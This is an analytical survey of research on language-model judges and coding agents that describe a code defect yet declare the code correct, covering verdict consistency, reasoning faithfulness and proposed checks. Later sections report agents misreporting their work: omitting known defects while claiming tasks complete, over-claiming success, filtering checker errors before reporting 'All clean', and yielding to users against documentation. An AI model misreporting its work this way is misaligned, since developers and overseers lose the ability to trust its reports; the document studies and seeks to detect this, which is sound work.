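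The stronger models didn't do better, which is the main evidence against the format being the cause. Sonnet 5 failed the verdict stage more often than Gemma, Llama or Nemotron, although strong closed models usually cope best with a required format. Hu and colleagues suggest caution because smaller models tended to write sparser records, which give VERA less to check. A better test would have each model explain its verdict freely and then copy that explanation into a record, and would compare the contradictions in the two.

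### Judges that disagree about the same records

Hu and colleagues also asked three LLMs to list any errors they could find in 3,000 records, without giving them the eight failure types. The researchers then sorted the resulting 41,365 labels into those types. Adding up the table's figures for the five flaw types gives these totals:

| Judge | All sorted labels | Verdict inconsistency | Share of the judge's labels |
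| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 10,097 | 152 | 1.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 10,299 | 422 | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20,948 | 2,205 | 10.5% |

GPT-4.1 found a verdict inconsistency in 5% of the records, Mistral in 14% and DeepSeek in 74%, assuming no judge gave the same record this label twice. DeepSeek reported about twice as many errors as GPT-4.1 overall but over 14 times as many verdict inconsistencies, so its general tendency to report more errors explains only a small part of the gap.

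According to the paper's text, Mistral was the judge that flagged the most verdict inconsistencies, external assumptions and alias errors. In the table, DeepSeek flagged the most of all three, and Mistral flagged the fewest alias errors. The text may be wrong, or the table's columns may be mislabeled. The range, from 152 to 2,205, is the same either way.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the open-ended prompt. A judge that doesn't list an inconsistency may have missed it or ranked another error as more important. When the researchers switched from the general prompt to the one with eight failure types, each judge changed 57% to 76% of its answers on whether a free-form explanation contained any error.

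The judges agreed much more when the researchers had flipped a verdict and the prompt defined the failure. This suggests that they can recognize an explicit contradiction but differ on what counts as one in less obvious cases. Beesetty's results with shared instructions support the same interpretation.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, found a similar problem outside code. Young gave models hints that pointed to wrong answers and collected 10,276 cases in which a model followed the hint. Three automatic methods classified the model's reasoning as acknowledging the hint as a factor in its answer in 70%, 74% and 83% of these cases. For hints in which someone suggests an answer, one method gave 54% because it required the hint to be a reason for the answer, while another gave 97% because it mostly checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Qwen3.5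 27B ranked first of twelve models by one method and seventh by another.

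## Experiments on whether the verdict depends on the written reasoning

A model may reach a verdict by working through the reasons it writes down, or it may settle on the verdict first and then write reasons to fit. Reading the explanation can't show which happened, so researchers change something, such as whether the model explains itself, where the explanation goes or what hints the prompt contains, and check whether the verdict changes. Most of these experiments use tasks other than code, such as checking facts or comparing two answers to a question. They show how language models can behave as judges, but not how often they behave this way when reviewing programs.

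### Removing the reasoning

If a model gives the same verdicts with and without an explanation, writing the explanation probably contributes little to them. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on answers to general questions, not code. Thirteen models chose the better of two answers or called a tie. The usual prompt asked for an explanation before the verdict, and a second version forbade explanations.

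Their test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs per question. The models saw every pair in both orders. Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model prefers answer $i$ when it comes first, −1 if it prefers answer $j$, and 0 for a tie. A consistent judge has $y_{ij} = -y_{ji}$, and the instability score is the share of pairs where this fails:

$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{15} \sum_{i<j} \mathbb{1}\left[y_{ij} \neq -y_{ji}\right].$$

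In the table, the number before each arrow is the average score in percent with explanations, and the number after it is the average score without them. The answers of varied quality came from six models, and those of similar quality all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Model | Varied quality | Similar quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 → 8.2 | 25.0 → 24.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7 → 9.5 | 26.9 → 26.6 |
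| Qwen3-235B | 9.8 → 10.6 | 33.1 → 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6 → 12.9 | 38.8 → 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5 → 14.2 | 39.6 → 41.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2 → 18.0 | 41.3 → 64.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 13.3 → 19.1 | 41.5 → 55.0 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3 → 15.2 | 43.6 → 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.0 → 14.1 | 46.0 → 41.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9 → 29.6 | 46.4 → 55.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 → 12.9 | 46.7 → 34.9 |
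| GPT-4o mini | 16.4 → 15.2 | 50.2 → 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 → 36.4 | 57.3 → 62.5 |

Without written explanations, ten of the 13 models became less consistent on the varied answers. On the similar answers, seven became less consistent, three barely changed and three improved clearly. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker models depend most on the explanation, and the large losses for Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku fit this. But GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 improved. Feng and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3 as a top model, although it was among the least consistent on similar answers when it gave explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, so the shorter prompt probably removed only the visible part of their reasoning.

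The score also measures consistency rather than accuracy. A judge that called every pair a tie would get a perfect score of 0. Similarly, a code reviewer that accepted every program would be consistent, even if some of the programs had bugs.

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) measured how accurately 16 small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, judged solutions to math, science and general questions, again not code. Each judge saw the question, the reference answer and another model's solution. Thirteen of the judges worked under two conditions. In one they answered with a single word, and in the other they could write up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning before the verdict. Each of the thirteen made 64,824 judgments per condition.

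Reasoning raised overall accuracy for seven of the 13 judges and lowered it for six. The best judge, Phi-4, scored 89.6% with one-word verdicts and 87.2% with reasoning. Eight judges were more accurate with one-word verdicts on math, and eight were more accurate with reasoning on general questions. Reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71% to 95% on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, but lowered Qwen2.5-3B's from 96% to 86% on a set of math word problems. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a judge that reasons at length can follow the plausible steps of a wrong solution and accept it. However, the one-word prompt also told judges to look only at the final answer, which is good advice when the judge can compare a number with the reference. The difference in accuracy therefore isn't due to reasoning alone.

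In the one-word condition, about 60% to 65% of the three best judges' errors were acceptances of wrong answers. These judges wrote no argument before accepting, so a model can favor acceptance without any written dismissal. This share understates the preference if most of the solutions were right. For example, if 800 of 1,000 solutions are right and a judge makes 105 errors, 65 of them false acceptances, it accepts $65/200 \approx 33\%$ of the wrong solutions but rejects only $40/800 = 5\%$ of the right ones.

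Laddha and colleagues give no such breakdown for the reasoned verdicts, so it is unclear whether reasoning weakens the preference. Some of the false acceptances may also be labeling errors. The automatic grader marks a solution wrong whenever it can't extract a final answer, so a judge's verdict is counted as an error if it rightly accepts such a solution. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a text, the six best judges with reasoning all scored between 79.2% and 79.7%. The judges could see the right answer, so their similar scores suggest they may have disagreed with the same faulty labels.

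There is less evidence from code. Reasoning before giving a verdict barely helped GPT-4-turbo in the experiment by Crupi and colleagues, but with its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B found many more violations in the C programs of Bayer and colleagues. Reasoning seems to matter least when the judge can compare an answer with a reference, and most when it has to work something out, such as how a loop behaves. Many bugs require a reviewer to do the latter.

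### Where the decision happens when reasoning comes first

Jin and Chen's models explained their verdicts only after giving them. Reasoning written before the verdict can influence it. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) examined what happens when the model writes the verdict.

In the fact-checking task, models read a claim with evidence and decided whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. Xu calls it a cherry-pick override when the evidence conflicts but the model picks a side anyway, which resembles contradictory acceptance. Four models did this on 21% to 48% of 150 claims that the benchmark labels as conflicting, although the prompt described the "conflicting" verdict in detail and gave three worked examples of it.

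Xu recorded the probability of each possible verdict at the point where one of the models, gpt-oss-120b, wrote its verdict. The required output had a field for reasoning followed by a field for the verdict. In 279 responses, the probability of the chosen verdict never fell below 0.99998. In the 57 responses with an override, "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely tokens. Xu concludes that the model has already committed to a verdict in the prose by this point, and that the verdict field only copies it.

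This doesn't show when the model made the decision. If $x$ is the prompt, $r$ the written reasoning and $v$ the verdict, then

$$P(v \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(v \mid x, r).$$

Xu measured only the last factor, which was close to 1 for the chosen verdict. The probability of that verdict before any reasoning, $P(v \mid x)$, could still be 0.5 if half of the arguments the model might write lead to it, and the verdict would then depend on which argument the model writes. But if the prompt alone settles the verdict, every argument the model might write will lead to that verdict, and the last factor will also be close to 1.

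A side result suggests that the prompt doesn't always determine the verdict. Xu ran the same model with the same prompts through two providers, using settings that always pick the most likely token, and the verdicts differed for 62 of 279 claims. Small differences between the providers' systems probably changed the reasoning, and therefore the verdict, in some of these cases. But they could also have changed a very close decision before the model wrote its reasoning, so the result isn't conclusive.

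If verdicts about code also follow the reasoning written before them, most contradictory acceptances in reasoning-first outputs should be dismissed faults, in which the model describes a bug and then excuses it in the written reasoning, as Devstral did with the one-byte overrun. Models should rarely describe a bug, offer no excuse and still accept the code. The chat-bison answer about command injection may be such a case, but that model dates from 2023. Contradictions without an excuse should be more common when the verdict comes first. Xu did not swap the order of the two fields, so this remains a prediction, and it is based on token probabilities from one model on a task other than code.

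Xu also tested whether the models could recognize the conflicts they overrode. In a new conversation, Xu gave each model the same claim and evidence and asked it to say, with quotations, whether the evidence pointed both ways. The check was reliable enough to interpret for only two models. GPT-5.6 Terra reported a conflict in 66% of its own overrides and Claude Sonnet 5 in 62%. For claims where they had correctly picked a side, the rates were 8% and 12%. The two models could therefore recognize most of the conflicts they overrode, though they may not have done so while writing the original verdict.

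Another experiment more closely resembles a model reporting a bug and then accepting the code. Each model first listed the evidence for and against the claim, without seeing the possible verdicts, and then received its own list and gave a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra still picked a side on 27 of the conflicting claims, and for 18 of those it had listed evidence against the side it picked. Claude Sonnet 5 picked a side on 33 and had listed opposing evidence for 23 of them.

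Writing the list first reduced overrides for three of the four models (from 29% to 18% for GPT-5.6 Terra), so what a model writes has some effect on its verdict. But GPT-5.6 Terra also wrongly reported a conflict for 20% of the one-sided claims, up from 9%. Much of its improvement came from reporting conflicts more readily rather than recognizing them better. Mistral Small 4 corrected 14 of its 32 overrides but produced 19 new ones. Given how often verdicts changed between providers, some of these corrections would probably have happened on a simple rerun.

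The labels are uncertain too. Two people independently reviewed 20 of the claims, and they never agreed that a conflict should stand. Some overrides may therefore be reasonable, like many of the accepted patches in the study by Shen and colleagues.

### Changing the cues and the reasoning a judge reads

Adding a hint that shouldn't matter can show whether a model writes its reasons to fit its verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compare two summaries, not programs. In most runs, the summaries were paraphrases of each other. The researchers labeled one as coming from a language model and the other as coming from an older summarization program, then swapped the labels, replaced them with a meaningless badge or removed them.

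Two of the five models often changed their explanations to suit the label without changing the verdict. Among answers with an unchanged verdict, the wording favored the label in about 43% for Mistral 7B, 25% to 35% for Llama 3.1 8B, and at most 10% for the other three. If a model reaches the same verdict with and without a particular reason, that reason probably didn't produce the verdict.

Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations with an unchanged verdict differed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would mean that the models rewrote them almost completely. This is hard to reconcile with their formula,

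$$\delta = \frac{1 - \cos(e_1, e_2)}{2},$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are vectors that represent the two explanations. A value of 0.75 requires a cosine of −0.5, which is very unlikely for two texts about the same summaries. In their tests with padded or more confident summaries, the same measure gives only 0.08 to 0.28. The higher figures may really be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the paper also defines.

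The study includes a rough comparison of giving the verdict before and after the reasoning. With the basic prompt, the model gives its verdict first and its explanation last. With an alternative called Proof-Before-Preference, the model first writes notes with quotations, then scores the summaries from those notes alone, and then gives a verdict. When the researchers revealed the true labels after showing swapped ones, the models changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts with the basic prompt but only 5% to 22% with the alternative. With a third prompt, which named the same criteria but kept the verdict first, the models changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts, no better than with the basic prompt.

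This suggests that writing the evidence first makes a verdict harder to sway. But the alternative also adds scoring and leads to far more ties, between 82% and 94% when the labels were hidden. A tie is the right answer for two paraphrases, but the verdicts may be harder to sway simply because the model nearly always calls a tie. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) changed the reasoning itself in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. Their judges assessed answers to factual and math questions, with or without the reasoning of the model that had answered. The table covers 500 factual questions, of which Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% correctly. Tu and colleagues report the judges' errors as shares of all questions, but the table gives them as shares of the wrong answers and of the right answers. The figure before each arrow is for the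 answer alone, and the figure after it is for the answer with its reasoning.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 58% → 74% | 6% → 6% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% → 57% | 25% → 15% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

After reading the reasoning, the weaker judges accepted many more wrong answers, whereas DeepSeek and Claude accepted far fewer. Tu and colleagues see this as evidence that strong judges can use the reasoning to find mistakes. But Claude also rejected nearly half of the right answers, and the gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers shrank from 62 to 48 points. Its overall accuracy still rose from 76% to 84%, because most of the answers were wrong, which favors a stricter judge. DeepSeek's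 gap grew slightly, from 46 to 52 points.

Even the strong judges accepted more wrong answers when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning than when Qwen3-8B, a weaker writer, did. In further tests, adding true but irrelevant statements to the reasoning made nearly all judges more likely to reject the answer, and adding false statements strengthened the effect. Judges therefore respond both to how well the reasoning reads and to whether it is true. A reasoning-first judge writes its verdict after its own reasoning, so a fluent dismissal of a bug might influence the verdict in the same way, though the experiment did not test this.

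*CodeCrash* (2025) added misleading comments to programs and asked models to predict the output. Comments do not affect what a program prints, but models followed them and then justified the wrong output. These cases are not contradictions, because the explanation and the answer agree. The task also differs, since the models were predicting output rather than judging correctness. Still, the results show that a false hint can shape both the answer and the reasoning about code. The outdated comment in the cache example from Hu and colleagues had a similar effect on a correctness judgment.

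### Four possible causes and how to test them

These experiments leave open at least four explanations for why a model describes a bug and then accepts the code. More than one may apply to the same answer.

The model may settle on "correct" before it writes the explanation, so that the bug it then describes doesn't change the verdict. This must be possible when the visible verdict comes first and the model does no hidden reasoning. When the reasoning comes first, the model would have to choose its verdict before writing the reasoning, without stating it. The differences between Xu's two providers suggest that this isn't always the case.

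Under **default acceptance**, the model accepts the code unless the evidence against it is very strong. The one-word verdicts in the study by Laddha and colleagues fit this explanation, as do the results on C programs, where models missed far more violations than they falsely reported. But GPT-4o rejected most of the correct MBPP programs when Jin and Chen asked it for an explanation, so the default can't be the same for every model and prompt. Instructions can also change the default. Telling judges to be lenient reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 87% to 77% in the one-word condition, apparently because it accepted more wrong answers, but changed Qwen3-14B's by only 0.1 percentage points.

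A model makes a charitable assumption when it assumes that the inputs or conditions that trigger the bug won't occur. The evidence for this comes from code, such as Claude Sonnet 5's answer about the kernel function `disk_seqf_stop`. Confusing "can terminate" with "must terminate" can look similar, since the model is in effect assuming that the program will terminate.

In a **last-step slip**, the reasoning leads to "incorrect", but the model writes the opposite label. Xu's probabilities suggest this is rare for one model when it reasons before giving its verdict. It may be more common with labels that are easy to mix up, such as a "yes" that could mean either the code is correct or it has a bug.

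For each pair of explanations, the table describes a test and the results that would distinguish them. Every test uses programs whose bugs the model described correctly before accepting the code. Some tests also use correct programs, where the table lists them.

| Pair | Test | Expected results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early verdict or default acceptance | Replace the reasoning with a plain statement that the bug violates the specification, then let the model write only the verdict | An early verdict stays "correct", while a default gives way to strong evidence |
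| Early verdict or charitable assumption | Cut the reasoning off after each sentence and ask for a verdict | An early verdict is "correct" from the start, while an assumption changes it at the sentence where it appears |
| Early verdict or last-step slip | Keep the reasoning and generate the verdict many times | An early verdict keeps coming out "correct", while a slip mostly turns into "incorrect" |
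| Default acceptance or charitable assumption | State in the prompt that the input that triggers the bug can occur | A default changes little, while a model that relied on the assumption now rejects the program |
| Default acceptance or last-step slip | Count contradictions in both directions on equal numbers of buggy and correct programs | A default produces mostly contradictory acceptances, while slips go both ways |
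| Charitable assumption or last-step slip | Look in the explanation for an assumption that would make the verdict right | An assumption is there to find, while a slip leaves no excuse |

Tests that cut or replace the reasoning require a model whose full reasoning researchers can edit, so they can't be run on models that show only a summary. Tests that add a warning to the prompt also need to include correct programs. Without them, a model that only became stricter, as Claude did in the experiment by Tu and colleagues, would appear to have stopped making a charitable assumption.

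## Models checking their own code, and coding agents at work

People wrote most of the programs discussed so far, but models now often check code that a model wrote. A model that misunderstood the task while writing a program might misunderstand it again while checking, which would make it more likely to accept incorrect code. An early controlled study found little sign of this, although the models it tested were poor judges of any model's code.

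### Judging incorrect programs that models wrote

*The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies counterfeits, which are incorrect model-generated programs that pass a weak check. On HumanEval, a counterfeit had to pass at least 10% of an extended set of tests. On ODEX, a set of tasks that use Python libraries, it only had to be short and syntactically valid. CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder wrote the programs. Each test set contained five correct programs and five counterfeits per problem, and the models judged them, predicted their output and tried to repair the counterfeits.

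CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 judged about 60% of the programs correctly on HumanEval and ODEX, and GPT-4 about 80%. Half the programs were correct, so these figures determine how well a model separated the two kinds. If $A_c$ is the share of correct programs that a model accepts and $A_f$ is the share of counterfeits it accepts, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{A_c + (1 - A_f)}{2}, \qquad A_c - A_f = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1.$$

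The gap was therefore about 20 percentage points for the three weaker models and 60 for GPT-4. For example, a weaker model that accepted 80% of the correct programs would have accepted about 60% of the counterfeits. Unlike GPT-4, these three models leaned toward accepting programs.

The models gave all of these verdicts after a chain of thought. Gu and colleagues also asked for the verdict alone, and found that reasoning first improved accuracy in most settings, but only slightly. This improvement doesn't necessarily mean the models accepted fewer counterfeits.

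The open models did no worse on their own programs than on programs by other models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are not part of this comparison because they never judged their own programs.

When asked to predict a counterfeit's output, models often gave the output of a correct program instead. In one case, a function was meant to sort the values at even positions of a list and leave the rest in place. It combined the two groups with Python's `zip`, which stops when the shorter group runs out, so it returned [1, 2] for the input [1, 2, 3]. Much as in a contradictory acceptance, GPT-4 correctly wrote that `zip` stops at the shorter list but then answered [1, 2, 3], which a correct program would return.

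For the repair task, the prompt told the model that the program was wrong but not why. In nearly every setting, the models succeeded less often at repairing a counterfeit than at writing a new program. Even in the best result, DeepSeek-Coder on HumanEval, repair beat a new attempt on only 35 of 81 problems. This suggests that the open models often couldn't find the bug even when they were told there was one, so they probably accepted many wrong programs because they missed the bug, not because they noticed it and dismissed it.

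### Errors that the judge forgave

Gu and colleagues read some of the wrong verdicts by hand and found a type in which the model "forgives an identified error". In their main example, a function counts consonants but recognizes only lowercase letters. GPT-4 pointed out that uppercase letters could lead to incorrect results, but then called the program correct, assuming that the input would be lowercase or that case didn't matter. The program fails one of the examples in the task description, and the prompt's instructions required a correct program to work for all inputs.

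The appendix gives four more examples, and they vary in how closely the model's concern matches the bug. One function should delete from a string `s` every character that appears in `c`:

```
for i in range(len(s)):
    if s[i] in c:
        s = s.replace(s[i], "")
```

The model correctly identified the removal of characters inside the loop as a potential problem, but then dismissed it because `replace` creates a new string each time. That is true, but it doesn't prevent the bug, because the number of passes is fixed at the start while the string gets shorter. With "abcde" and "ae", an example from the task description, only "bcd" is left by the fifth pass, so the program crashes when it looks for a fifth character.

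In another example, the function should return the largest divisor of n that is smaller than n. It tries every number from n − 1 down to 2 and returns nothing if none of them divides n, so it fails for every prime number. For 7, it returns nothing instead of 1. The model noticed that the function also returns nothing when n is 0 or 1, and reasonably assumed that such inputs wouldn't occur. But it never mentioned primes, which fail because of the same missing line.

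A third function is supposed to delete every "i" from the string "it is icy", and it returns a fixed string. The model objected that this wouldn't work for other strings, which the task doesn't involve. If the output is wrong, the cause must be a detail of the fixed string that the model didn't mention, such as its spacing.

Gu and colleagues don't count how often each type of failure occurred. These examples also show that a count of dismissed bugs could wrongly include explanations that raise and then dismiss a concern about something else. To avoid this, a judge model sorting the explanations would have to compare each concern with the known bug.

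### Newer models and their own mistakes

The HumanEval part of this experiment would be hard to repeat with a current model because the model would write few wrong programs to judge. In *Grading the Graders* (2026), the generated code solved all 164 HumanEval problems without any checking step, as well as six problems the researchers wrote to be difficult. Recent evidence about self-checking therefore comes from longer tasks.

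*FeatureArc* (2026) has coding agents add features to a program in stages, so that a mistake in one stage can affect the next. Hidden tests check each stage. After a failed stage, the agents failed to notice the earlier errors 94.9% of the time. The requirements were mostly clear. In a check of 60 stages, the first failed expectation was stated outright in a current or earlier specification in 34 cases and followed from the specifications in another 12. For the patches studied by Shen and colleagues, by contrast, the issue often didn't require the behavior that the stricter tests checked.

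The agents also wrote and ran their own tests, but the results only weakly predicted performance on the hidden tests. In comparisons between runs of the same stage, the average pass rate on the hidden tests was 52.9% when the agent's final tests had passed and 47.9% when they had failed. The agents usually dismissed a final failure without checking whether the test had already failed before their change. This resembles dismissing a known fault, but the small difference in pass rates suggests that many of the failed tests were wrong or irrelevant. Counting every dismissed test failure as a contradictory acceptance would therefore greatly exaggerate the problem.

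*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports a related gap. Models correctly stated the constraints on their code while planning, then broke them in the code and overstated their compliance. They knew the constraints but may not have noticed the violations. A reviewer who reads a correct plan could easily assume that the code follows it.

Since 2024, the main change has therefore been in where the mistakes occur. Models can now easily write short programs that most of them once got wrong, but agents working on longer tasks still fail to notice most of their earlier errors.

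### Leaving out a problem or contradicting it

An agent that works for an hour ends with a short report, which is often the only part the developer reads. When the agent claims in the report that the work is done, it is in effect declaring the code correct. Its explanation is spread over the report and the log of everything it wrote and ran, so it can hide a bug it knows about without contradicting itself in the report.

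| During the work | In the final report | Type | How to notice it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent found the fault | The fault and a claim of success | Contradiction | Read the whole report |
| The agent found the fault | The fault and a reason to ignore it | Dismissed fault | Check the reason |
| The agent found the fault | Only a claim of success | Omission | Read the log |
| The agent missed the fault | Only a claim of success | Unnoticed fault | Test the code |

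*DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, includes a case in which an agent identified a defect in a file but never changed the file. The three visible tests passed anyway. In its final report, the agent didn't mention the defect and declared that all tests were passing and that the task was complete and "ready for downstream release". The statement about the tests was true, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt the report. The benchmark labels this behavior as induced, so the example can't show how often agents do this in ordinary work.

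In a run described in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), the final message from OpenAI's Codex CLI began by stating that both requested functions were implemented, but later disclosed that the agent's own tests had failed because a package was missing. The code also failed the hidden test. The study counts this run among its 13 confirmed over-claims because of how the message opens. The contradiction is mild, since an agent can write a function without being able to run it, and anyone who read past the opening would have known to check the code.

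OpenAI's newest models have become worse at disclosing such problems. The overview of the November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol describes both as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on this, titled "Blocker Deception".

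These are omissions rather than contradictions, and they concern obstacles in general, so the resulting code may be correct, incomplete or untested. In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) repeats a headline from The New Stack that GPT-6.2 Astra is twice as likely to hide coding failures, and notes that the headline doesn't name the comparison model. Without the underlying rates, "twice as likely" could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%.

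Other agents did better in a set of small tests. For *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), 14 combinations of agent and model worked in repositories that offered a shortcut that looks finished. Most of them never took the shortcut and reported the job as done in 12 runs, while Codex and Gemini CLI each did so twice. Twelve runs are too few to rule out a fairly common problem. An agent that did this 22% of the time would still get through 12 runs without doing it once in about

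$$(1 - 0.22)^{12} \approx 5\%$$

of such tests. The scoring also relied on fixed lists of phrases, so an unusually worded claim of success could have escaped it.

The same study also had users insist on something that the repository's documentation contradicts. Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along in all six replies without pointing out the conflict, but Claude Code, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never did this. If the agents that went along had read the documentation, they too left out a problem they knew about. This result suggests that agents may leave a problem out partly because the user seems not to want to hear about it.

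### Reports from real coding sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined conversations between developers and agents in real projects. They sampled 435 reports, one per session, and checked each claim against the log of the work that preceded it. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57.

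The 37% is much higher than the rates in the small tests, but the definition is much broader. It includes a wrong number of files, a fix pushed to the wrong branch and a guess about a bug's cause presented as fact. It also doesn't separate faults the agent knew about from those it missed, so the figure isn't a rate of omission or contradiction.

A separate collection contains 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. In one case, an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 search results to 20,000 and told the user that a new search would show everything. It had missed the code that made the page request only 100 results each time, so the edit had no effect.

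The category closest to a contradiction is a misreported check, where the claim conflicts with or goes beyond the result of a test or lookup. It accounts for 21 claims, or 6%. Even here, the agent may not have seen the fault. One agent ran a code checker but kept only the lines of output that contained the word "Checked", which filtered out any error messages, and then reported "All clean." A later run found a formatting error and showed that the same summary line can appear alongside error messages.

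The shares in this collection cover only the problems that users caught. Omissions are probably underrepresented because they are hard to catch when nothing in the report looks wrong. Resolving the caught problems took a median of three more user messages and about six minutes of recorded agent time.

### What a code-review log would need to record

Yang and colleagues studied conversations about an agent's own work, so their data don't show how often a review tool comments on a defect in someone else's change and then approves the change. Counting such cases would require a log that records which version of the code each comment and approval refers to, because the defect may have been removed before the approval.

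It would also need the tool's instructions on what should block a change. Human reviewers often approve a change while suggesting small improvements, and a tool that does the same isn't inconsistent. Some tools may only be able to comment, so the lack of an objection isn't a verdict. Finally, someone has to establish whether the defect was real, for example from a later fix, a failing test or an independent review. Otherwise, the count would include invented faults in correct code.

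The sample should include approvals that nobody complained about, and it would have to be large. If 1% of approvals contradicted a comment on a real defect, a sample of 435 would contain only about four such approvals.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a method that could help estimate, before a new model's release, how often it describes a bug correctly and then declares the code correct. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and used an automatic grader to label the results for disallowed content. The same could be done with past reviews of code whose defects are already known. OpenAI warns that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviors, so people would still need to read the reviews that the grader flags and a sample of the rest.

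## Trials of ways to catch or prevent the contradiction

Besides using structured records and training on symbolic execution traces, researchers have tried to correct wrong verdicts by running the model's proposed fix or by running the program on an input that should make it fail. Having a second model read the explanation would take less work, but there seems to be no published trial of this on code.

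### Running the proposed fix

Jin and Chen built a filter to reduce false rejections. It starts when a model answers "no" and proposes a fix. The filter then runs the original program and the fix on the benchmark's tests, and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. Four outcomes determine the final verdict:

| Original program | Proposed fix | Final verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
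| Passes | Passes with the same outputs | Correct |
| Passes | Fails | Correct |
| Fails | Passes | Incorrect |
| Fails | Fails | The filter uses only the benchmark's tests, and the model reviews the code up to two more times. If this settles nothing, "incorrect" stands |

The next table gives the average error rates of the five models in percent, before and after filtering.

| Benchmark | False rejection | False acceptance |
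| --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 54.8 → 16.3 | 3.7 → 4.6 |
| MBPP | 69.0 → 28.9 | 4.4 → 4.5 |
| QuixBugs | 51.0 → 24.0 | 14.5 → 16.5 |

False rejections fell for every model on every benchmark, but the filter didn't cause all of the changes in the table. Gemini's false acceptances on HumanEval fell from 7.8% to 6.4%. The filter never changes a "yes", so the runs must also have differed in some other way.

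The comparison also overstates the filter's benefit because the filter uses the benchmark's own tests. A reference solution should pass those tests, so running them would clear nearly all the correct programs without any model. Many of the remaining false rejections probably come from the extra steps, such as GPT-4o writing a test with the wrong expected output. In a real review, the code has often already passed the existing tests, so the filter would depend mostly on GPT-4o's tests. Filtering each rejection takes two sets of program runs, up to two more reviews and the writing of GPT-4o's tests, which Jin and Chen store for reuse.

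The filter runs only after a model answers "no", so it does nothing about contradictory acceptance. It may also create some cases. On QuixBugs, four of the five models each accepted one more buggy program with the filter, probably because the tests were too weak to expose the bug. The models had initially rejected these programs, and explanations for correct rejections nearly always described the right symptom. If the filter changes only the verdict, the developer gets a "yes" with an explanation that still describes the bug.

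### A second reader for the explanation

A check for reviews that describe a bug but accept the code has to cover accepted code. One option is to give a second model only the first model's explanation and ask which verdict that explanation supports. If the answer differs from the first model's verdict, the system flags the review. This takes one short model call per review and needs no tests.

Jin and Chen's consistency check resembled this, but GPT-4o saw the verdict as well as the explanation, and they used its labels only to count contradictions. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), a study of ambiguous wording, also used a separate model to classify the reasons behind verdicts. It noted that a verdict and its stated reasons can contradict each other, but didn't measure how often this happened or whether the classifier would give the same label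 twice.

A flag could send the review to a developer. If the system instead overrides the first verdict, the result depends on how often the stated faults are real. Suppose a model accepts 1,000 programs, of which 100 are buggy. Its explanations state the real fault for 40 of the buggy programs, close to the 38% that Shen and colleagues found, and an invented fault for 18 of the 900 correct programs (2%). A second reader that notices every stated fault would overturn 40 wrong verdicts and 18 correct ones, so the number of wrong verdicts would fall from 100 to 78. But if the model invents faults in 8% of the correct programs, the reader would overturn 72 correct verdicts, and the number of wrong verdicts would rise to 132.

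If $p$ is the share of flagged programs that are really buggy, overriding reduces the number of errors only when $p > 1/2$. The threshold changes if the two errors have different costs. With a cost of $C_A$ for a false acceptance and $C_R$ for a false rejection, overriding pays when

$$p > \frac{C_R}{C_A + C_R}.$$

A team that considers a missed bug four times as bad as a needless rejection should override the model's "correct" verdict when more than 20% of the flagged programs are buggy.

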